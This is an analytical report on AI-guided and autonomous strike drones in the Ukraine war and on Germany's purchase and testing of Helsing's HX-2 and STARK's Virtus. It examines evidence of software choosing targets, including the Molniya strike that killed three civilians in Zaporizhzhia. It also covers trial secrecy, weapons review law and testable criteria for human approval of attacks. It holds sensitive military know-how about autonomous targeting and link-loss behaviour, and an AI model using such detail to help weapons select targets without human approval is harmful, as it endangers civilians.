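Even the lower figure would justify the price of the module, which starts at $150 and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. If a $1,000 drone hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $6,700. With the module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, each hit costs about $1,500.

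Commanders seem unlikely to give up this gain, which comes from attacks in which a pilot has already confirmed the target. The figures therefore support letting software steer the drone, but not letting it choose the target.

Drones with such guidance were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones its industry built that year. In September 2026 the defence ministry said the number of AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The rise was from a low base, however, and Salon reported the same month that AI-guided drones seemed to be a small share of the total and that nobody had reliable numbers.

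According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, the ministry said in August that its units were using over 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to hit targets. It said it eventually wants such technology on every drone at the front. In trials the following month, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

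### The Fourth Law's module

The Fourth Law's module is a camera and a small computer that fit between the front rails of another manufacturer's FPV drone. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving lorry in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry and the software took over. One algorithm followed the target, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the lorry's outline.

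The pilot selects the target, at least in the version that was in mass production in early 2025. The guidance just described is only the first step in a five-step plan by the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk. The third step, which the company was already testing, is software that finds targets by itself. Once the plan is complete, the pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would then fly there in radio silence, drop its bomb and return.

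Another Ukrainian firm, ZIR System, has the same ambition. The company says its software already detects targets from a kilometre away and can tell infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks apart. These are the makers' own plans and claims, backed by a demonstration in The Fourth Law's case. They do not show that any unit has attacked a target its pilot had not chosen.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

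The best evidence of software choosing what to hit comes from a Russian drone called Molniya. Volunteers first built this small aeroplane from foam and plywood in garages, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. In the standard model, the operator designates the target, and the software then follows whatever moving object stands out from the background. The software doesn't distinguish a tank from a bus, so it relies entirely on the operator's choice.

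In 2026 Russia began testing a more capable version of the Molniya drone. On 6 July about six small drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them to a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and the New York Times later reported that one drone's software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. On its approach, that drone struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

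The evidence is unusually good. Investigators found video cameras in the wreckage but no antennas through which an operator could have steered the drones. Two of the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells from $249. Because the Russians had not encrypted the data, Ukrainian specialists could read both the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed what the drone should attack. Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

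It is less clear how much the software decided, because the accounts differ even though they all go back to the same investigation. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone fully autonomous. The Hindustan Times says operators sent it to an area without designating a target. But according to a longer account by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, people had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where it picked the exact point to hit. Salon therefore calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting.

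The narrower description seems better. People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and software selected which part of it to hit. This still gave the software a real judgement to make, because an operator watching the video might have seen people nearby and turned away. But the three deaths apparently resulted from bad flying, not a bad choice of target. The drone hit a wall on its way to the tanks, and it could have done the same if a person had chosen the tanks in advance.

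### The V2U

Another Russian drone, the V2U, probably leaves more decisions to its software. After examining captured V2Us, Ukrainian military intelligence concluded that they can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres.

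United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that the V2U can select targets itself, but that operators could also fly it by hand over a mobile-phone connection with a Ukrainian SIM card. The drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems for this, according to CSIS, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. Operators therefore could not approve an attack by these later drones during flight.

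The V2U has no modem, which suggests that its software chooses the target but does not prove it, since a drone without a modem could also fly to fixed coordinates. But the V2U also carries a computer and a neural network trained to recognise objects, which it would hardly need to reach fixed coordinates. CSIS reasonably concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

CSIS writes that seven V2U drones left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose the target themselves and decided as a group. The incident is weaker evidence of autonomy because V2Us recovered in the next two months still had modems. An operator may have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the drones.

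Outside observers generally find it hard to tell whether a person or software is flying a drone. An operator of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian strike drone, said in an interview that he can switch on an AI feature for the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job". But when Ukrainian specialists studied footage of Lancets striking naval drones, the Lancets' manoeuvres suggested to them that a person had been steering.

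The V2U uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, as do the reconnaissance drones of the German firm Quantum Systems. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that Helsing uses Jetson computers too. The drones differ instead in their software and in whether a person can still communicate with them.

### Ukraine's own self-targeting drones

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had spent months testing a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers "in autonomous mode" as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

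Fedorov's account of the tests is credible because he was in a position to know about Crimea and was admitting to something that many governments want to ban. The Ukrainian news site Censor.NET reports his assurance that the tests killed no civilians. That is harder to rely on, because independent observers cannot easily investigate in occupied territory, and Ukrainian forces cannot see whom a drone without a video link has hit.

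His remark about 2024 conflicts with what researchers reported soon afterwards. In March 2025, Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet in use in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). That June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones still generally needed an operator to identify the target. Units may have kept a few early attacks secret, or "autonomous mode" may have meant only that software flew the last stretch after a pilot had locked on, which would not have been new.

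The Hornet, a drone Ukraine uses against supply lorries far behind the front, may be a more regular example. Nick Brown, an analyst at Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If nobody confirms those targets, the human is out of the loop after launch. But Brown did not say that the targets go unconfirmed, and a satellite link or a relay drone could let an operator approve them even at that distance.

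| System | Who selects the target | Can it choose one itself? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law's module (Ukraine) | Pilot, on the video | In testing in 2025 | Company statements and a demonstration for CSIS |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Possibly software, in an area that people choose | Reportedly yes | Outside analysts |
| Molniya, standard version (Russia) | Operator | No | CSIS's analysis of open sources |
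| Molniya, version tested in 2026 (Russia) | Operators chose the site, software the exact target | Yes, at least within the site | Wreckage and readable code |
| V2U without a modem (Russia) | Probably software | Yes | Captured hardware |

### Ukraine's policy on human approval

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS examined the question in 2025. Officers and officials described a common practice in which a person decides on each attack and can override the software. They wanted to automate nearly everything else, mainly because Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia.

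In September 2026 the defence ministry still stressed that a human makes the decision to use the technology, the Hindustan Times reported. Taken literally, this is weaker than a promise that a human approves each target, because a soldier who launches a Hornet towards a supply road has also decided to use the technology. The ministry may have meant more, as it was commenting on trials in which a pilot was present. But the wording would also allow the tests that Fedorov described, and the German defence ministry's promise of a human decision "without a gap" has the same weakness.

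The official language has therefore changed less than the practice. In early 2025 Ukraine's soldiers said that in practice a human decided on every attack. By late 2026 a former minister openly described exceptions, without presenting them as a breach of any rule.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also gave a practical reason for restraint. He said the operator will not disappear soon, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own may make an error along the way and endanger civilians or its own side. In the procedure he described, however, the operator guides the drone to the area, and if contact breaks off, the drone searches for the target by itself, so the operator may not see what it is about to hit.

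### How the German promises compare

The HX-2's crews say a person confirms the target before the software takes over, which is also the common practice with other AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Helsing's "in or on the loop" promise is therefore no stricter than what many Ukrainian units were already doing without such a promise.

In 2025 Helsing said that in Ukraine the HX-2 turns back if it loses contact before anyone has approved a target, whereas UNN's expert describes a drone that keeps searching. If Helsing still follows this stricter rule, it deserves credit for a limit that some other drones in the war apparently lack. The limit also makes the HX-2 harder to sell to a brigade that could buy a drone without it.

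The pressure to drop such a limit grows with distance. An FPV pilot can usually find a target on the video before the jamming becomes too strong, so software that also chose the target would add little. Far behind the front, a drone may lose its link long before it sees anything, and if it turns back, the flight is wasted. The long-range HX-2's job is closer to the Hornet's than to an FPV drone's, so experience with short-range drones is weak evidence that the HX-2 will keep human approval.

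Makers have only partial control over how their drones and modules are used. Dozens of manufacturers install The Fourth Law's module in their drones, which military units then fly with different warheads and in different ways. ZIR builds on a free autopilot, ArduPilot, which lets a user upload a mission to find and attack targets in a chosen zone without any communication. VGI-9's PIN code stops an enemy who captures the drone, but it does not restrict the army that owns it. Nvidia, a component supplier, told Tom's Hardware that its modules are not designed for military purposes and that it cannot track them after sale.

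Quantum Systems told CSIS that final decisions should remain under direct human control. But its Vector drones pass targets to heavier strike drones, such as the Ukrainian-built Nemesis, and those drones' crews decide whether anyone checks the target again before the attack.

Helsing has more control over its drones than these firms because it builds both the HX-2 and its software and can update them by radio. It can withhold the function that searches for targets without a link. But it cannot make an operator look carefully before confirming a target, or stop a commander from assigning one tired soldier to too many drones. Nor can it rely on training it doesn't run. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which is enough time to learn how to turn them on but hardly enough to learn when to distrust the target marked on the screen.

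A permanent lock on the search function would make Helsing's promise much stronger, but it would also give a German company a veto over how another country defends itself. Ukraine has good reason to dislike such dependence, and Helsing itself says that democracies should control the ethical trade-offs. If the customer can unlock the function, Helsing can honestly promise only that its drone allows human control. STARK's co-founder Florian Seibel accepted this in 2024, when he left the use of such functions to the customer.

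## The Bundeswehr's trials and purchase of the HX-2 and Virtus

The Bundeswehr signed contracts for Helsing's HX-2 and STARK's Virtus in February 2026. Since 2025 it has tested how well the two drones fly and hit their targets, and whether their warheads work. Officials say an operator decides before each attack, but no published contract clause requires this, and no trial results on how well operators decide have been published.

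The drones Germany is buying also differ somewhat from those Ukraine flies. The Bundeswehr gave the makers its own specifications, according to MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“*, so the German versions no longer count as combat-proven and have to pass extensive German tests. The low hit rate in the leaked Ukrainian evaluation may therefore not apply to the German HX-2. Helsing has said that the drone turns back if it loses contact before an operator has approved a target, but the company was describing its settings for Ukraine, so this may not apply to the German version either.

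### STARK's Virtus

The Virtus takes off vertically, so it needs no catapult. STARK vice-president Josef Kranawetvogl said in Volksstimme's *Deutsche Drohnenwaffe ist komplett* that it can fly more than 100 kilometres and stay in the air for over an hour. He said the drone recognises targets while flying over an area and is meant to attack tanks, air-defence missile sites and radars. These are among the easier targets to tell apart from civilian objects, but his description does not limit the drone to them.

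STARK's drones performed poorly in early tests. In autumn 2025 the tabloid Bild reported that one had missed its target several times in Bundeswehr trials and that a drone had crashed in a wood. The Financial Times reported problems in trials with the British military as well. Tobias Pflüger, who collected these reports in an article for the anti-militarist research group IMI, noted that Bild's account was very favourable to Helsing and that a former editor-in-chief of Bild had been Helsing's head of communications since August. This connection is a reason to be cautious about the comparison between the two firms, but it doesn't explain the problems in the British trials.

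According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which Pflüger quotes, the drones in those German trials carried no live warheads. The Bundeswehr wanted to measure accuracy, assess the software and train future operators. The software assessment could have covered how an operator approves a target, but its criteria and results are not public.

### Trials without live warheads

The Bundeswehr had bought the drones for these trials in April 2025 and planned to evaluate them by the end of the year, Calibre Defence reported. In a further trial in early December, soldiers at the army's combat training centre in the Altmark, in Saxony-Anhalt, used reconnaissance drones, AI-supported command software and strike drones from several manufacturers as one system. The strike drones again flew without live warheads, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Németország sikeresen tesztelte új kamikazedrónját* (2025).

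The Bundeswehr then tried more complex scenarios at Ohrdruf in Thuringia, with stationary and moving targets. It called the results positive in a press release, which appears in Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung's *Unbemannte Systeme der Bundeswehr*, but did not give hit rates or name the strike drones it had used.

According to the Bundeswehr's release, the drone circles until it receives a target over the data link. The operator sees the target on the screen and can then send the drone against it. The release says the AI-supported systems can then act on their own ("Die KI-gestützten Systeme können danach selbstständig agieren"), which makes them hard to jam. By this account, a human orders the attack (in the loop), but possibly nobody supervises the drone afterwards (on the loop). The Bundeswehr does not explain whether "act on their own" covers only terminal guidance or also re-identification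 of the target.

At both sites the Bundeswehr used C2-UMS Bw, a command program it had developed itself, to combine the different drones. If operators approve attacks in this program, the Bundeswehr owns the most important screen in the process and could describe the approval step publicly without revealing any company's secrets.

In November 2026 troops flew both drones with inert warheads at the Rūdninkai training area in Lithuania, near the Belarusian border, according to a Reuters report that 72news.ru relayed. A few days earlier German soldiers there had tested Clarity, Helsing's software for proposing targets, for the first time. Clarity's operators, like Altra's, would be unable to see what the software has left out. Reuters did not report that the soldiers had connected Clarity to the drones.

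### The contracts and the Bundestag's conditions

Germany's finance ministry has to submit every military purchase above €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee. In February 2026, Reuters saw the two submissions for the strike drones. According to taz's *Bundeswehr entscheidet über Drohnen*, they provided for a first tranche of about €536 million and seven-year framework contracts worth more than €4.3 billion in total.

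Press figures for the individual contracts fit these totals. Die Welt reported that the HX-2 contract was worth €267.7 million, almost exactly half of the first tranche, for 4,350 drones, with an option for up to 20,000 more. Forsal repeats these figures. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives similar numbers, with about €270 million for 4,300 HX-2s and the same sum for 2,200 Virtus drones. The defence ministry did not publish quantities, as taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag* noted.

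Die Welt's figures work out at about €61,500 per HX-2, more than three times the price that the New York Times reported from the factory. The German contract also covers simulators, training material and technical equipment, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

The committee approved the purchase on 25 February 2026 but capped the orders at €1 billion per firm and required the ministry to report to it. The cap affected STARK more than Helsing. The Financial Times had reported that STARK's contract could reach €2.86 billion and Helsing's €1.46 billion.

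The committee also reserved a vote for itself on later orders, but reports differ on when the ministry needs it. According to MOPO, the ministry needs it before ordering any more drones under the contracts. According to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026), the ministry needs it only for orders above the €1 billion ceiling. In that case, the ministry could spend about €730 million more with each firm without another vote. Defense News (2026) supports MOPO's account, reporting that any use of the options depends on mature technology and lawmakers' agreement.

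None of the conditions in these reports concerns human approval of attacks. The committee's job is to control spending, but it was also the only body outside the government that had to agree to the purchase.

### Has Germany ordered thousands of drones, or only test drones?

Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (November 2026) reported that firm orders so far cover only drones for qualification. According to the trade site hartpunkt, which it cited, the Bundestag allows series drones to be bought only after they have qualified. MOPO had written in February that the first tranche was for several thousand of each model.

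Most of the other evidence favours Großwald's version. The news agency dts reported on the day of the vote (*Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt Beschaffung von "Kamikazedrohnen"*, 2026) that the Bundeswehr would first order a fixed number of drones. The ministry could use the full sum originally planned only after the makers proved that their products qualify, and it did not have to buy the optional quantities. The taz also understood the deal as public money for two firms to finish developing their products.

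The most likely explanation is that the contracts provide for several thousand drones from each company, and the Bundeswehr has placed firm orders for only some of them. No official source has published the number ordered, so Großwald's claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

How much of the order is still open affects human control because a buyer has the most influence before it commits to a purchase. If most of it is, the ministry can refuse to go ahead until Helsing and STARK make the changes it wants, such as an approval that expires soon after the data link fails.

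The procurement office has confirmed that the contracts contain "Abbruchkriterien" (literally "break-off criteria"). These almost certainly set out when the Bundeswehr can end a contract, not when to break off an attack, because the office mentions them together with innovation clauses as a response to the rapid development of drones.

### The trials with live warheads

STARK and the warhead maker TDW ran the first test with a live warhead in December 2025, before the contracts. They detonated charges for the Virtus at a blasting site in Bavaria. Volksstimme reported that, according to STARK, the charges pierced more than 800 millimetres of armour steel. The test covered only the explosive charge and involved no flight or choice of target.

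The Bundeswehr's own live trials followed in 2026. STARK's Virtus completed them at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The procurement office dates the tests of both drones to the week of 9 November, perhaps because it was announcing the end of the whole campaign. Important parts of the trials took place at the Bundeswehr's weapons test centre in Meppen.

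In the trials, the drones had to hit "vorgegebene Ziele" (specified targets) reliably, and their warheads then had to work as intended, according to *Loitering Munition* by the procurement office BAAINBw (2026). Because the testers specified the targets, nobody had to work out whether a vehicle was military, already destroyed or surrounded by civilians. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) describes the office's photographs, which show each drone just before it hits a tank.

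Even the accuracy result is hard to interpret, because the office did not disclose how many drones it fired or how many hit. If it fired ten and all hit, the true hit rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at which ten hits in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The safety of the warhead is a separate matter. Kranawetvogl said that STARK was qualifying its systems under NATO rules. For fuzes, such rules generally require at least two independent safeguards against accidental detonation, for example when a soldier drops a crate. A fuze can meet these requirements and still detonate against a civilian vehicle, because it works without any information about who chose the target or why.

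To establish fitness for service, the Bundeswehr has to examine how all the components of a system work together, as well as its accuracy and safety. This overall qualification was still under way in November. In early October, hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) had described the verification of both drones as close to completion. According to the taz, the authorities class the drones as munitions instead of aircraft, which makes certification easier. Aircraft certification mainly tests whether something can fly safely, so the easier route probably has little effect on how anyone checks human control.

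| Trial | Warhead | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundeswehr, autumn 2025 | Not live | Accuracy, software, instruction of operators | None; press reports of misses by a STARK drone |
| Altmark, December 2025 | Not live | Reconnaissance drones, command software and strike drones together | "Milestone", no figures |
| Blasting site in Bavaria, December 2025 (industry) | Live, no flight | Penetration of armour | More than 800 mm of steel |
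| Ohrdruf, after the Altmark trial | Not stated | The same combination against stationary and moving targets | "Positive", no figures |
| Virtus in August and HX-2 in November 2026 | Live | Hits on specified targets, effect of the warhead | Both passed, no figures |
| Lithuania, November 2026 | Inert | Flights during a brigade exercise | None |

Operators may well have approved every attack in these trials. The Bundeswehr has not published how long they took to decide, how often they rejected a target the software had marked, or whether testers ever gave them a wrong target.

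BAAINBw wants the first drones delivered before the end of 2026 so that soldiers can start training. How much operators learn about the software's limits will depend largely on this training. The tank brigade in Lithuania is to receive the drones from 2027. Magyar Hírlap reported that the army plans one roughly company-sized unit for medium-range strike drones by 2027 and five more by 2029.

### Does anything require a human to approve each attack?

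Official descriptions of the drones all place the operator's decision before the attack. In February the defence ministry explained that the onboard sensors detect targets independently and show them to the operator, and that the drone can attack once it has received clearance, according to dts. The ministry added that a human always keeps control of the engagement. According to the papers for the budget committee, an operator on the ground assigns a target, which the drone then attacks autonomously. BAAINBw wrote in November that the drones strike "nach Entscheidung durch den Bediener" (after a decision by the operator).

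Together, these statements and the account from Ohrdruf describe a human in the loop, which is stricter than Helsing's own promise of a human "in or on the loop". They are good evidence of how the Bundeswehr intends to use the drones in normal conditions. The ministry's explanation also indicates that the German versions include automatic target recognition, which Helsing's sales chief said in 2025 that Ukraine would not use.

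But officials gave these descriptions to the press and to a committee that was approving money. They do not show whether the software prevents attacks without approval or whether soldiers merely have orders not to attempt them. They also do not cover a drone that loses its link before the operator has seen a target. The Bundeswehr could have it return or let it search alone without contradicting what officials have said about the normal case.

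The far-right AfD put some of these questions to the government in a parliamentary inquiry. The defence ministry answered for the government at the end of March 2026, five weeks after the committee's vote, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026). Asked who is responsible if a software error leads an autonomous system to attack civilians, the ministry said it could assess this only in a specific case. Asked whether the Bundeswehr makes firms such as Helsing disclose their source code to rule out hidden functions, it said it makes contractual provision for key technologies. This could mean full access to the code or only a right to have the product maintained.

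The ministry said the design of its contracts influences how contractors train AI software and thereby ensures compliance with the law and with rules of engagement. So the contracts contain provisions on the AI. A requirement for human approval would naturally belong among them and may be there, but the ministry quoted no such clause.

The ministry also distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which Germany rejects, from weapons with autonomous functions under human control and from merely automated weapons. It did not categorise the HX-2 or the Virtus. Both presumably belong in the second category as long as an operator assigns the target. A drone that searched for a target on its own after losing its link would be harder to place there.

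### The German weapons review

A requirement for human approval could also come from the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges Germany to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The defence ministry, which also buys the weapons, conducts this review itself. A 2016 service regulation makes a steering group led by the ministry's lawyers responsible for it.

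Such a review usually covers whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A drone with an ordinary anti-tank warhead should pass the first two tests with little trouble. Target recognition makes the third harder, because the result depends partly on how often the software mistakes other objects for targets, and that rate varies with the surroundings. Software that finds a lone tank on the range at Meppen may do worse on a Lithuanian road full of timber lorries and tractors.

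The answer also depends on the mode. If an operator approves each target, reviewers can treat the drone much like a guided missile. If the drone searches without a link, they need reliable error rates for the places where the army expects to fight, and they must consider that nobody can call off the attack. The Bundestag's research service thought that attacks without a continuous link were lawful only within narrow limits. The ministry's reviewers could reach the same view and permit the drones only if a person approves every target. This condition might then appear in a manual or in the rules of engagement. But Article 36 does not require human approval, so a weapon can pass the review without it.

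The way Germany is buying these drones makes their legal review harder. BAAINBw says that development, testing, qualification and preparation for use can partly overlap. This gets weapons to soldiers sooner, but it means lawyers have to review a product that is still changing. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to repeat the review when a modification alters how a weapon functions. A software update that let the HX-2 search for targets on its own would be such a modification, even though the drone would look the same.

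States do not have to publish their weapons reviews, and few do. No German review of the HX-2 or the Virtus is public, and it is not publicly known whether the ministry has completed one. In its answers to the AfD, the ministry repeatedly referred to compliance with international law but did not mention a weapons review, though the AfD had not asked about one by name.

### Secrecy and objections

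The procurement office gave no reason when it withheld the hit rates in November. One obvious possible reason is that an enemy who knows how often a drone misses can estimate how many it must shoot down. In its answer about source code, the ministry cited national security and technological sovereignty. These are reasonable grounds for protecting the code, frequencies and performance figures, but much weaker grounds for withholding the rule on who must approve an attack, especially as the ministry already says in general terms that a human approves it.

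Members of parliament mostly objected to other things. Dietmar Bartsch of the Left Party complained that firms that already had plenty of investors' money were receiving public funds to develop their products. The Greens concentrated on Peter Thiel, the American billionaire and Trump supporter who has invested in STARK. Their budget expert Sebastian Schäfer criticised the government for having no information of its own about who owns the company. Defence minister Boris Pistorius replied that Thiel held a single-digit percentage stake and had no access to operational matters, and that STARK had assured the ministry of this in writing.

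Pistorius also said that nobody knows whether drones will still dominate war in five years. That is a good reason to keep orders small and hold regular votes, which would give the committee more chances to ask about human control.

Pflüger objected shortly before the vote that Germany was about to buy the drones without ethical criteria for their use, although such criteria had been central to the debate over armed drones in 2020 and 2021. The public was instead discussing whether the drones worked. His claim is slightly too strong, because the ministry promised human control on the day of the vote. But the promise was a single sentence and set no criteria. In its answer to the AfD, the ministry still wrote that guidelines for weighing the risks of AI "werden sich [...] ergeben" (will emerge) from its AI concept, which did not come out until the summer.

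Supporters of such weapons had seen the same gap. Metis (2022), a research institute at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, urged the Bundeswehr to try again to acquire strike drones. It also called for an official doctrine on uncrewed systems, above all on the responsible use of autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. The Bundeswehr signed contracts for the drones less than four years later, several months before the ministry's concept appeared.

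## How an outsider could check a human-control claim

German officials say an operator decides before each attack by the Bundeswehr's new strike drones, but neither they nor the manufacturers have published a test that could prove this claim false. Helsing has proposed a new way to test military software. Much of it would help an outside checker, but it does not cover human approval.

### Helsing's proposal for assurance

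Assurance means the testing, qualification and certification that show a weapon is fit for use. In its white paper *Software-defined assurance* (2024), published the month it presented the HX-2 drone, Helsing complains that armies approve a weapon once, as a single package of hardware and software, and then leave it unchanged until a major upgrade perhaps ten years later. That approach suits a howitzer better than a drone whose software may change several times a year.

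Helsing wants approval to be continuous. Engineers would repeat the tests after each update, and the software would keep recording how it performs in use. An army could approve a system for one kind of operation first and add others later.

The company also wants armies to approve software for use on many platforms. Engineers would define a fixed interface between software and hardware, test the software by itself and then try it on each aircraft. This saves work, but human control depends on the drone's camera and radio as well as the software, so an outsider would have to check it again on each drone. Software that marks targets well on a drone with a movable camera and a strong radio gives the operator much less information if the camera is fixed and the picture keeps freezing.

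Another of Helsing's principles is that armies should test systems together, because drones in a swarm can behave in ways that no test of a single drone reveals. There are too many combinations to write a requirement for each, so Helsing would rely on simulation. Its remaining principle is that AI needs its own path to approval, because engineers train a model on data, while most existing standards assume that someone wrote the code by hand.

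Testers would judge performance within an "operational design domain", a standard description of the conditions in which the army expects to use the system. For a strike drone, it might specify daylight, open country and certain types of tank. Good results in those conditions would not show how the drone behaves on a forest road in snow. The description should also cover the data link. If the testers assumed a working link, a drone that loses it is operating outside the conditions for which the army approved it. Helsing wants software to report such cases so that engineers can cover them in the next round of tests, but does not say that the drone should break off its attack.

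In *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, a software research institute in Munich, say that a system that loses its connection should fall back on behaviour engineers have specified in advance. It should be "cautious by default" and return control to the operator as soon as the link is back. They acknowledge that stopping can itself mean failing the mission, so an army would still have to decide what counts as cautious.

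Helsing's best idea for an outside checker is that the customer should own and control the test data, the simulators and the models in them. The German version, Helsing's *Softwaredefinierte Assurance* (2024), names the armed forces as the owner. Companies could develop and maintain this material but not control it. Helsing's reason is that many firms should be able to supply approved systems. Customer control would also reduce the risk that a manufacturer picks, even unintentionally, test images that its software handles well.

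The white paper has no passage on who approves an attack or how to test an operator's judgement. It mentions human operators mainly as the people who used to connect systems that could not communicate with each other. The omission is partly excusable because Helsing is describing a process to which an army can add any requirements it likes, including human approval. But Helsing discusses fatigue and screen design at some length in its ethics statement, and it could naturally have explained how to test for them in a paper about proving that weapons are trustworthy.

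### Updates make old checks obsolete

Under continuous approval, a member of parliament who watched a convincing demonstration in March may know little about the drone that soldiers fly in June, because its software may have changed. Helsing wants standards that allow rapid re-approval, for example after engineers have retrained an AI model on new data. Army Recognition, a trade publication, expects the Bundeswehr to be able to update its drones' "autonomy modes" on a much shorter cycle than older weapons.

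This problem is not unique to Helsing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which examined 240 testing practices, calls it the "evidence currency problem".

The remedy is to tie every test result to the exact version of the software tested. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* is a good guide to what that version should include, because its definition of software covers data, operating procedures, test plans and user manuals as well as code. A change to the user manual that has operators confirm targets sooner, for example, can weaken human control even if the code stays the same.

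Repeating every test after every update would take too long. Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only the parts of the safety case that a change affects. They hope to see it demonstrated between 2027 and 2029. This approach relies on someone correctly judging what a change affects. For example, a new video compression method could delay the picture by two seconds, so that the operator approves an attack on a scene that has already changed. Engineers could miss this because video compression seems unrelated to human approval. Running a short, fixed set of human-control tests after every update would be safer. Helsing's proposed infrastructure could enforce this, since it would block the release of software that had not met its requirements.

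### Turning "a human decides" into testable statements

An outsider cannot test the claim that "a human decides", because it does not specify which decision the human makes, when, or based on what information. Diplomats have not found wording that is much more exact. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons spent part of 2025 discussing "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

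An older American rule is more precise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) examines, requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". A tester can set a time limit, cut the link to the operator and see what the weapon does, although the rule does not guarantee that a person approves each target.

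The table does the same for the German promises. It lists seven statements that together would come close to what most people mean by "a human decides".

| Statement | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| No warhead arms unless an operator has confirmed this target | Locked software settings, design of the arming mechanism, bench tests | Manufacturer, fuze supplier, procurement office |
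| The operator saw the target on current video before confirming it | Time-stamped mission logs with the video as it appeared on the screen | The army that flew the mission |
| A drone that loses its link before confirmation does not attack | Trials with the link cut at different points | Manufacturer, Bundeswehr test centres |
| After confirmation, the drone attacks that target or nothing | Trials in which testers remove or swap the target while the link is down | Manufacturer, Bundeswehr test centres |
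| Trained operators reject most wrong targets in the time available | Tests of operators who are shown wrong suggestions | Armed forces, makers of simulators |
| Nobody can switch on a less restrictive mode unnoticed | Update records and a list of who holds the keys | Manufacturer and customer |
| The army investigates attacks on the wrong target | Incident reports, including those from outside the army | Armed forces, defence ministry |

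The rule about arming is attractive because it concerns the warhead rather than how the software interprets the scene. Designers could add a condition to the fuze's existing safeguards, for example a code that the ground station sends only when an operator confirms a target. A drone that dived without the code would still hit hard, but it would not explode. Neither Helsing nor STARK has said whether its drone works this way.

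But the code would show only that someone had confirmed a target, not which one. If the link then failed and the drone mistook a tractor for the confirmed tank, the warhead would already be armed. The word "this" in the statement implies that the drone attacks the same target the person confirmed, which therefore needs the same kind of trial as Helsing's 99.9 per cent claim about re-identification.

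Locked settings are hard to verify because, even if an army let inspectors read its software, it could upload another version as soon as they left. This is why the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

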